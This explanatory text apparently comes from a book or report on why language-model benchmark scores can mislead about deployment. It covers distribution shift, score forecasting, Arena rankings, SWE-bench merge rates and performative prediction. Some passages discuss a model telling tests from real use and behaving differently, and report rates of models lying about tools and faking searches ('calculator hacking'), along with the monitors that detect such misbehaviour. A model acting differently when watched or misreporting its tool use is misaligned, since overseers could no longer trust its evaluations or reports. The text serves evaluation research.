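Unequal training on benchmark-like tasks may also explain why language models' rankings differ more between benchmarks than image classifiers' rankings do. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal training would make the rankings agree in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on that benchmark.

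Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without practice, the average $\tau$ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of model pairs. With practice, it rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88 per cent. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a benchmark of open questions, the average $\tau$ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

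The agreement may be somewhat lower on other benchmarks, because the team left out six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. More importantly, the new ranking shows which model will be best after fine-tuning. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own task, but Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing remains useful for someone who will use a model unchanged.

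### Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning on tasks a program can grade, for example by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running tests on a piece of code. Benchmarks contain the same kinds of tasks because automatic grading takes little effort. A model can therefore practise a benchmark's format as well as its subject matter during training. It learns to work through a self-contained problem and put a short answer where the grader checks for it, and it is rewarded on the same right-or-wrong basis that the benchmark later uses. A better score may reflect better mathematics, more familiarity with this format or both.

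In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to separate the two by briefly training every model with reinforcement learning just before the test. The method needs no training set, only one example with its answer and the test questions without their answers. Each model first practises on the example to learn the format. It then answers each test question many times and is rewarded for giving the most common answer.

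Training a model to give its own most common answer can raise accuracy a great deal without any information about the right answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40 per cent of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up in more than 15 per cent. The right answer is the most common, so training makes it more frequent, and the model may end up giving it almost every time. If a wrong answer is the most common, training reinforces that one.

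Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, an open maths model with 7 billion parameters, and to versions of it that other researchers had improved by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After all the models received the same further training, the difference almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's solutions and kept its advantage. Models trained on half of a test set did almost as well on the other half, so memorisation of particular test questions does not explain the result.

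Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their method is itself reinforcement learning on maths problems, so it could also teach the base model some of the same skills. The published scores may also come from different test conditions. Either way, the 27-point difference is real for someone who uses the models as they are, at least on problems like those in the test. It is weaker evidence that the improved versions would do better at a different kind of reasoning.

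The method also has a practical advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because its results depend less on the choice of data. On one maths benchmark, accuracy varied by more than 16 points between fine-tuning datasets, but by less than one point when Wang and Heckel changed the method's single example.

### When practice for the test is useful

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. Developers also have good reason to train a model on the tasks it will perform. But the comparison is incomplete, because the runners' goal was to win the race itself, whereas a benchmark stands in for other work.

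*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured the effect of choosing pre-training text for its similarity to benchmarks. Its method converts benchmark questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their content, then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question. A document scores highly if it ranks near the top for any question. A simple classifier then learns to predict these scores for the whole collection, and the developer keeps the tenth of the text with the highest predicted scores.

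When the researchers used questions from the training sets of ten common benchmarks to target those benchmarks, their models needed 35 to 55 per cent of the compute to match the accuracy of models trained on other filtered collections. Removing documents that overlapped with the test items lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so contamination explains very little of the gain.

The cost appeared on other tasks. For models with 7 billion parameters, the results in per cent were:

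| How the researchers chose the text | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| An existing filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1, compared with the existing filter. Suppose a share $w$ of a model's work in deployment resembles the ten benchmarks and the rest resembles the 39. Targeting the ten is then worthwhile if $1.7w>2.1(1-w)$, or $w$ is above about 55 per cent. A developer who looked only at the ten common benchmarks would have seen a 1.7-point improvement whatever the value of $w$.

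The trade-off was worse when the training text was chosen for a single benchmark. In smaller training runs, a model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scored 61.5 per cent on HellaSwag but only 28.7 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model trained on text chosen for MMLU scored 53.0 per cent on MMLU and 50.8 per cent on HellaSwag.

Targeting a broader set of benchmarks worked better. Models trained on text chosen for its similarity to the 39 benchmarks did at least as well on the ten untargeted benchmarks as models trained on text chosen by the existing filter. In a separate test, accuracy on the ten stayed flat as the number of targeted benchmarks rose from one to five, then improved with more. This is good evidence that practice on many kinds of test question can carry over to new ones. However, the ten are fairly similar to the 39, because both groups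 consist of established benchmarks, most of which use short questions with a known answer.

Training on benchmark-like tasks can also correct a score that is too low. Wang and Heckel tested models on a clinical benchmark in which a model reads a patient's history, examination and test results and names the disease. Base models did poorly before training on tasks in this format, but afterwards were about as accurate as doctors. A hospital that planned to train a model in this way on its own records would have underestimated it from the first score, but one that planned to use the model unchanged could have relied on that score, provided that its patients and records resembled those in the benchmark.

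## How inputs in deployment differ from benchmark items

A hospital can compare a sample of its own records with a benchmark before it relies on the score. The comparison is harder for a general assistant, because its users can ask for anything and their requests change over time. Benchmarks cover only part of that range. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses real bug reports, but Epoch AI points out that it mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known Python projects.

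### Prompts from other times, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They kept about 479,000 English conversations and used only the first prompt and answer of each.

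LENS divides the prompts by time, user group and place. For time, it cuts the collection into twelve equal parts, called months. For user groups, it sorts internet addresses by how early each one appeared and how many prompts a day it sent. For place, it uses nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. Each of the 192 settings takes training prompts from one subset, such as Tokyo, and test prompts from another, such as California.

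They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets. This gave 81 models, which learned to imitate the answers that OpenAI's models had given. Each one then competed with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the same part as the test prompts. Both answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The results in per cent, averaged over the three base models, were:

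| What differed | Settings | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44 | 37 | 16 | 0.54 |
| User group | 56 | 87 | 2 | 9 | 0.61 |
| Place | 72 | 88 | 1 | 9 | 0.05 |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73 per cent is the average share of comparisons that a model lost to its oracle, not a fall in accuracy. An answer can lose because it is slightly less detailed, so a model whose answers were always correct but always a little worse than the oracle's would lose 100 per cent of its comparisons.

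The average also combines very different results. When only time differed, the model with older training prompts lost about 54 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, not far above the 50 per cent expected of equal models. Its disadvantage tended to grow with the age of its training prompts. One model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53 per cent of all comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30 per cent. Time may have mattered less than user group or place partly because the training periods overlapped, while the training sets for different user groups or places did not. The oracle for month 7 was trained on months 0 to 7, and its competitor's training prompts came from the first half of that period.

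The distance between the prompts does not explain the pattern. MAUVE compares the content of two collections of text and gives a value near 1 when they are alike. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. By this measure, user groups differed slightly less than months did, yet the loss rate between user groups was twice the rate between months. The loss rate between two models trained on random samples of all the prompts would be a useful control, but the paper's tables give a random baseline only for the similarity measures. Seegmiller and Preum also do not describe repeating the comparisons with the answers in reverse order, which would have shown whether GPT-4o favoured one position.

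The finding about the prompts also applies to large general models, because it does not depend on which model answers them. In an exploratory reading of 90 pairs of prompts, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit format instructions, and heavy users often reused a template. The loss rates are much less applicable to large general models, because each model in the study learned from at most 10,000 prompts, often from a single group, while the developer of a general model can train on many groups. Doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not lower the loss rate, but both sizes are small by current standards. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its current customers' requests and then offers it to new customers.

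### Text and scores from year to year

Thomas and colleagues studied the effect of time on a larger scale, starting with the web pages that developers use for pre-training. In three collections that begin in 2013, documents became longer, their topics changed and their wording grew steadily less like that of the first year. Changes in how the pages were collected explain part of this. The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when the organisation that supplies the pages widened its coverage.

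To find out whether the drift affects models, the team trained a separate model, with 411 million parameters, on each year's text from each collection. Let $L(s,t)$ be the loss of the model trained on year $s$ when it predicts text from year $t$. Some years' text may be harder to predict for any model, so the team subtracted the loss of the model trained on year $t$ itself:

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

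If the 2016 model has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2020 and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.00, the excess loss is 0.10. In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger when the test text came from after the training period than when it came from before. A deployed model is always in the harder of these two situations, because its training data come from the past.

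The team then examined benchmark scores, using 12 datasets of dated items, including news questions, patents, court decisions, medical abstracts and reports of software vulnerabilities. It tested two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on two of these datasets. In SCIDOCA, a model reads a paragraph from a scientific article with the citations removed and has to match each gap with the right paper. Both models did worse on more recent articles. In StreamingQA, which asks about news from 2007 to 2020, both did better on more recent news. A single score for all years would show neither trend.

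These trends do not show that the models' knowledge was out of date. All the news in StreamingQA was several years old when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. In SCIDOCA, the possible answers are the papers that the article cites, so if newer articles cite more papers, the task becomes harder for any model. Thomas and colleagues do not separate these causes. For someone who only wants to predict a model's accuracy next year, the cause matters less than whether the trend will continue.

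Recent data can also help in training. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify software vulnerabilities, keeping the number of labelled examples fixed. Taking all the examples from the latest year, instead of from all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.6 percentage points. In pre-training, recent text usually improved predictions of general web pages and medical abstracts, but made no clear difference for scientific papers from another source.

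### Forecasting the next score

Thomas and colleagues treat the estimation of future accuracy as a forecasting problem. For each model and dataset, they list the scores by year or by month, $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and predict $a_{T+1}$ from the earlier ones alone. Pooling all the items into one benchmark score roughly corresponds to predicting the historical average:

$$\hat a_{T+1}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t$$

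The simplest alternative is to predict that the latest score will repeat itself, $\hat a_{T+1}=a_T$. Exponential smoothing is a compromise that keeps a running value,

$$m_t=\alpha a_t+(1-\alpha)m_{t-1},$$

and uses $m_T$ as the forecast. With $\alpha=1$ this is the latest score, and with smaller values older scores count for more.

Suppose a model's accuracy was 80, 78, 76 and 74 per cent in four successive years and 72 per cent in the fifth. The historical average predicts 77 per cent for the fifth year, 5 points too high. The latest score predicts 74, 2 points too high, and smoothing with $\alpha=0.5$ predicts about 75.8. None of these three methods extends the downward trend, whereas fitting a straight line would. But trends often stop, and on the real yearly data a straight line did worse than the latest score.

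The team tested these methods on 13 open models. It ran six of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 19 models in all. It also tried Chronos-2, a forecasting model that other researchers had pre-trained on many kinds of time series. The average errors in percentage points were:

| Forecast | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
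| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest score reduced the error by about a third on yearly data (about one percentage point) and by about a fifth on monthly data (less than half a point).

Smoothing probably helped on monthly data because averaging several recent months removes some of the noise in single-month scores. Yearly scores have little noise to remove. If a dataset has 10,000 items a year, or about 830 a month, the standard error for a model with 70 per cent accuracy is about 1.6 points on a monthly score and 0.5 points on a yearly one.

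Recent scores helped much more on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The historical average had a mean error of 15.5 points in predicting the next month's score, compared with 8.5 for the latest month's score. Contamination could explain some of this, since a model is more likely to have trained on older problems. But when both the forecasts and the targets used only months after each model's training data ended, the latest score's error was still 39 per cent lower than the historical average's.

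A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better choice of model. If every model's accuracy falls by three points, a forecast that misses the fall will be three points too high for all of them but will still rank them correctly. Thomas and colleagues therefore split each forecast error into the average error over the 19 models and a remainder specific to the model. On monthly data, forecasts based on the latest score had 19.8 per cent less error than those based on the historical average, but only 3.3 per cent less after they removed the error shared by all the models. Choosing a model by its latest monthly score worked worse than choosing by the historical average. Chronos-2 did better than the historical average at both forecasting scores and choosing models. With yearly data, both Chronos-2 and the latest score roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points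 of accuracy.

The historical average failed worst on a dataset in which models classify scientific papers by subject from their titles. It ranked Llama-3.1-70B first in all 11 target years, although Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them. Most of the scores in the average were from earlier years in which Llama had been ahead.

### Rankings for different groups of users

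Pooling the judgements of different people can also hide which model is best for each group. Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model $a$ beats model $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_a-s_b)/400}}$$

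On Arena's rating scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated model wins a vote. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth on Arena's website in early May 2026. By this formula, the first would beat the fiftieth in 57 per cent of votes. (The paper gives 53 per cent, which is the result of using $e$ in place of 10.) A position near the top of the list is therefore weak evidence of which of two models a particular person will prefer.

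Researchers fitted one ranking of 52 models to about 89,000 votes with a clear winner, plus ties, in 116 languages, and hundreds of other rankings to smaller groups of those votes. The models' scores were much further apart in rankings for a single language or language family than in the overall ranking, which suggests that people who write in the same language agree more with one another. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families. Grok-4, one of the five, came last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

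The kind of request mattered much less by itself. A ranking based only on votes for coding prompts, or only on votes for creative writing, predicted the votes it was based on about as poorly as the overall ranking did. But some combinations of language and task, such as coding in English and creative writing in German, had a different winner.

These results need checking on new votes, because Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes and then measured how well it predicted those same votes. A ranking of 52 models has 51 adjustable score differences, so it can often fit 50 votes almost perfectly whatever the voters' preferences are. This is the same problem as with training error, and Grok-4's last place could be partly due to chance. Random groups of votes produced less spread than the language groups, which is evidence of a real effect if the random groups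 were equally small.

The paper also reports that five rankings together cover over 96 per cent of the votes, compared with 21 per cent for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five predicts the winner with enough confidence. But two confident rankings in opposite orders could cover every vote, since one of them would always be right. High coverage is useful only if one knows in advance which ranking applies to which user. Language is a natural basis for choosing the ranking, because the prompt's language is known before anyone votes.

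### Automatic checks and the people who use the output

People judge the answers on Arena, but a program scores them on most benchmarks. Even if the inputs in deployment matched the benchmark's exactly, users could have a different standard for a correct answer, which would be a form of concept shift.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares passing tests with being ready to merge on a small set of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, give or take 19 points. METR's staff also reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) and found that none could be merged into the projects without further work. The main problems were missing tests, formatting and general code quality.

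In a later and larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. These covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They could accept a pull request or ask for changes, and they gave a reason when they turned one down.

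Reviewers do not always agree, even about good code. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent would become 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the attempts passed the tests and about 23 per cent were good enough for the maintainers, or 33 per cent after the adjustment. The test score therefore considerably overestimates the share of issues that the agents resolved to the maintainers' satisfaction.

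Some of the rejected code worked but was long-winded or did not follow the project's conventions. Other rejected code broke another part of the project or did not fix the reported problem. The tests had missed those failures, so differences in taste explain only part of the gap.

The agents also had only one attempt each, while a human programmer usually revises a pull request after comments from the maintainers. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

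Automatic tests can also be too strict, so that acceptable code fails them. OpenAI attributes this to the tests having been written to check one particular change. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every pull request that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such pull requests on 27 issues, and they found acceptable code for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found far more cases of overly strict tests, but it covered only problems that a strong model often failed.

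It is less certain whether the gap is growing. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank when METR left out GPT-5, which had not led the benchmark on release. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

### When the model changes its own data

People act on a model's output, and their actions can change the data, so the deployment distribution can depend on the model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A traffic forecast, for example, can lead drivers to take another route, which changes the traffic.

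In this case there is no single distribution $D$. There is a different distribution $D(\theta)$ for each choice of the model's parameters $\theta$, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this relation the distribution map. The quantity that matters after deployment is the performative risk:

$$R_{\text{perf}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\text{loss}(\theta;z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is an example, consisting of an input and its outcome. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data used to score them. An ordinary held-out test uses data from before deployment, so it measures only the parameters' effect on the predictions.

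*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of borrowers default at the basic interest rate. Each extra percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to add half a point to the default rate. If the lender predicts a probability $\theta$ for the whole group, the actual rate is

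$$p(\theta)=0.10+0.5\,\theta$$

A model trained on a lender's old data predicts that 10 per cent of borrowers will default, and a held-out test on the old data confirms it. The lender then raises its interest rates, and 15 per cent default. If the lender retrains the model on the new data, the prediction becomes 15 per cent and 17.5 per cent default. Each round of retraining brings the prediction closer to 20 per cent, where it matches the default rate. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point to the default rate, the predictions would keep rising until they reached 100 per cent.

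At 20 per cent, the model is the best one for the distribution that it produces, and further retraining changes nothing. It does not have the lowest performative risk, however. With squared error, the performative risk is

$$p(\theta)-2\theta\,p(\theta)+\theta^2=0.10+0.3\,\theta$$

The performative risk is 0.16 if the lender predicts a 20 per cent default rate and 0.10 if it predicts that nobody will default. The second prediction is wrong, because 10 per cent still default, but it keeps interest low and makes the outcomes more uniform and so easier to predict. A model can therefore lower its performative risk by changing people's behaviour instead of predicting it more accurately. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies yes-or-no outcomes like these and reports that minimising performative risk leads to different predictions from minimising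 ordinary risk, and also changes how the data develop over repeated deployments.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the usual response as retraining whenever the data have changed. Each new model then changes the data again, so the model in use is never the best available. Some predictions are also meant to change the outcomes that are later recorded as data. If a hospital's sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may count the alert as a false alarm. In that case, the more sepsis the alerts prevent, the less accurate the model will seem.

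Language models affect their future inputs. Users change how they write to a model as they learn what it can do, which may be why later prompts in WildChat were longer and more detailed. People also publish model output, and some of it ends up in later models' training data. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on two of their web collections. The estimated share of such text was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases typical of AI writing, such as "rich tapestry". Detectors make mistakes, but the phrase frequencies are separate evidence of the change. Most of the other trends in web text began well before 2022, so AI-written text can explain only part of the drift.

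An agent's actions determine what it reads next, even within a single task. Two agents may start from the same bug report, but if one runs the tests and the other edits a file, their next inputs differ. Errors can compound in long tasks for the same reason. The held-out guarantee still works if each complete task, from the bug report to the finished change, counts as one item, since the tasks themselves can be i.i.d. The score then applies to new tasks in which the surroundings react to the agent as they did in the benchmark. In real projects, those surroundings include people who answer questions, ask for revisions or change their minds. A recording of what one agent read cannot replace a test of another agent, because the second agent might never have reached the same situations.

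A language model may also be able to tell a test from real use, and then behave differently in each. Benchmark tasks often have neat, self-contained wording and invented names, and a model trained on many automatically graded tasks could easily have learned to recognise them. How misleading the test can be depends on how much its inputs differ from real ones. Suppose someone sees an input that is equally likely to come from the test or from real use, and has to guess which. If $\text{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, the best possible guesser is right with probability $(1+\text{TV})/2$. If even that guesser is right only 60 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.2, and no behaviour of the model can be more than 20 percentage points more common in real use than in the test. That margin is still far too wide for a rare but serious failure, such as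 deleting a user's files. If the guesser is always right, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any difference in behaviour. Making the test inputs more like real ones reduces the distance and so tightens the bound.

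## How to estimate performance in deployment

A developer can make a benchmark score better reflect real use, without writing new items, by giving more weight to the items that resemble what users send. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Suppose a benchmark has 800 easy and 200 hard items, and a model gets 95 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones right. Its score is $0.8\times95+0.2\times60$, or 88 per cent. If 30 per cent of users' inputs are easy and 70 per cent are hard, the same two accuracies give a weighted score of $0.3\times95+0.7\times60$, or 70.5 per cent.

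The general formula multiplies and divides by the probability of each input in the test. With $\ell(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$,

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x P_Q(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x P_D(x)\,\frac{P_Q(x)}{P_D(x)}\,\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big]$$

The weight $w(x)$ is how many times as common an input is in use as in the test. In the example it is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, for an easy item and 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, for a hard one. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

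$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times0.375^2+200\times3.5^2}\approx390$$

The standard error rises from about 1 percentage point to 2.4, because the estimate now depends mostly on the 200 hard items. Adding 500 hard items would reduce it to 1.3 points, while adding 500 easy ones would leave it at 2.4.

The weights require no labels from deployment, only an estimate of how common each kind of input is there. For ordinary text, where hardly any input occurs twice, a developer can train a classifier to tell benchmark items from deployment inputs. If the training data has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives an input a probability $s$ of coming from deployment, the input's weight is $s/(1-s)$. If the classifier can always tell the two apart, the weights are useless because no benchmark item resembles a deployment input.

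Reweighting also fails when the deployed model receives a kind of input that the benchmark lacks, such as digits from the writers missing from the digit reader's benchmark. It fails too when accuracy within a kind changes. If the hard inputs in deployment are harder than the benchmark's and the model gets only 45 per cent of them right, its overall accuracy is 60 per cent instead of 70.5. Finer categories make such a change less likely but leave fewer test items in each category.

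### Sampling past use

A random sample of past requests avoids both problems, at least for estimating past performance. A log of last month's requests is a fixed collection, so a computer can sample from it at random. Drawing at random ensures that the sample meets the conditions of the held-out guarantee, even if the requests came in bursts or mostly from a few heavy users. If the labels are correct, accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the whole log, with the usual margin of error.

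The guarantee does not cover next month's requests, because they could not have been sampled. Applying the result to them also requires an assumption about how much use will change. Forecasts based on scores with recorded dates can help to check that assumption.

The logged answers came from the model in use at the time, so to learn about a new model, a developer has to generate new answers to the old requests. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the next model write the reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast for the new model, and after its release the team ran the same checks on real conversations with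 it. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

For GPT-5.4, the team used conversations with GPT-5.2. It fixed the forecasts after the release but before any of its members had looked at the outcomes. Some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
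| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted that calculator hacking and invented facts would become less common, and both became more common.

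The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. In three of its six misses, the test showed no change because neither the old nor the new model had failed on any of its prompts about extremism.

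Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Overall, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average error was no lower. It was also closer for 8 of the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates selected for having changed, and nobody knows in advance which rates those will be.

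Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. In the published data for GPT-5.4, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the old model's rates.

OpenAI's later forecasts have been harder to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, forecast harassment in about 56 per 100,000 replies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also explains that OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because the company had since changed the simulation. Under the new procedure, the two models did not differ significantly in harassment, so most of the sixfold difference between the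 forecasts probably comes from changes in the procedure or the traffic.

### Conversations that began with another model

In these simulations, the new model continues a conversation that an older model shaped. If the new model had been answering from the start, the user might have written something else. Williams and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. The rates from the two sets of conversations differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

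Most of the largest errors came instead from simulated tools and settings that did not quite match the real ones. Because of this mismatch, GPT-5.4's rates in the simulation differed from those in real use even when it continued its own conversations. The mismatch seems to be the main reason the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It is an engineering problem, and OpenAI has since changed the part it suspects of causing it. The GPT-5.6 forecasts also compare one simulation with another, so errors common to both partly cancel.

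The effect of the older conversations may not stay small when the model changes more. Successive GPT-5 models are fairly similar, but users could send a model with new abilities requests that the old logs do not contain.

Simulating coding agents is harder because each action depends on files, programs and websites outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools. A third model was shown pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated record in only 11.6 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, once the imitator could consult the original record, the project's code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A simulation that looks real to the third model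 could still lead an agent to misbehave more or less often than it would in real use.

Real conversations have the advantage that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of both the real and the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of the items in each group of conventional tests. Because so few test items resembled real conversations in this respect, reweighting the tests could hardly have reproduced ChatGPT's traffic.

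### Labels and privacy

Nobody can read a million conversations, so the labels come from a program that makes mistakes. Suppose a fault occurs at a true rate $\pi$, the program detects a share $s$ of the cases, and it wrongly flags a share $\phi$ of the good replies. The rate it reports is

$$s\pi+\phi(1-\pi)$$

If the true rate is 20 bad replies per 100,000, and the program detects 90 per cent of them but also flags one in every 1,000 good replies, it reports about 118 per 100,000. A new model that halved the true rate would lower the reported rate only to about 109. People can correct for this by checking random samples of the flagged and unflagged replies, although missed cases are so rare that finding any takes a large sample of unflagged replies.

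Williams and colleagues used the same automatic checks before and after each release, so their comparison measures how well they forecast the results of those checks. It would not reveal a consistent error in the checks themselves.

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can use and how well it can label them. The study left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The rates describe only the remaining conversations, so someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to work on documents may see different rates. Before any analysis, a program removed identifying details from the text, and OpenAI suspects that this caused false alarms for invented facts in its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

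Outside researchers usually have no access to such logs, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that governments and independent researchers also need to know how models behave under realistic conditions. They can use the public WildChat collection as a substitute. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. In 64 per cent of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for rough comparisons, but not for estimating a rate precisely.

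### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures matter even if they occur once in a million uses. If a model fails at a rate $p$, the probability that $n$ independent tests contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that gives such a clean result at least a 5 per cent chance is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures over 10 million uses. To bring that number down to 3, a developer would need 10 million tests without a failure.

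The bound also assumes that the checks detect every failure. If they detect only a share $s$, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real records of serious misbehaviour, and 97.6 per cent of the monitor's verdicts were correct. On 63 borderline records, its detection rate was 69 per cent. At that detection rate, 10,000 tests without an alarm would give a bound of about 4.3 failures per 10,000.

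OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A failure that never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur in about 5.5 of every 100,000 tasks. A few days after releasing the card, OpenAI added a note warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

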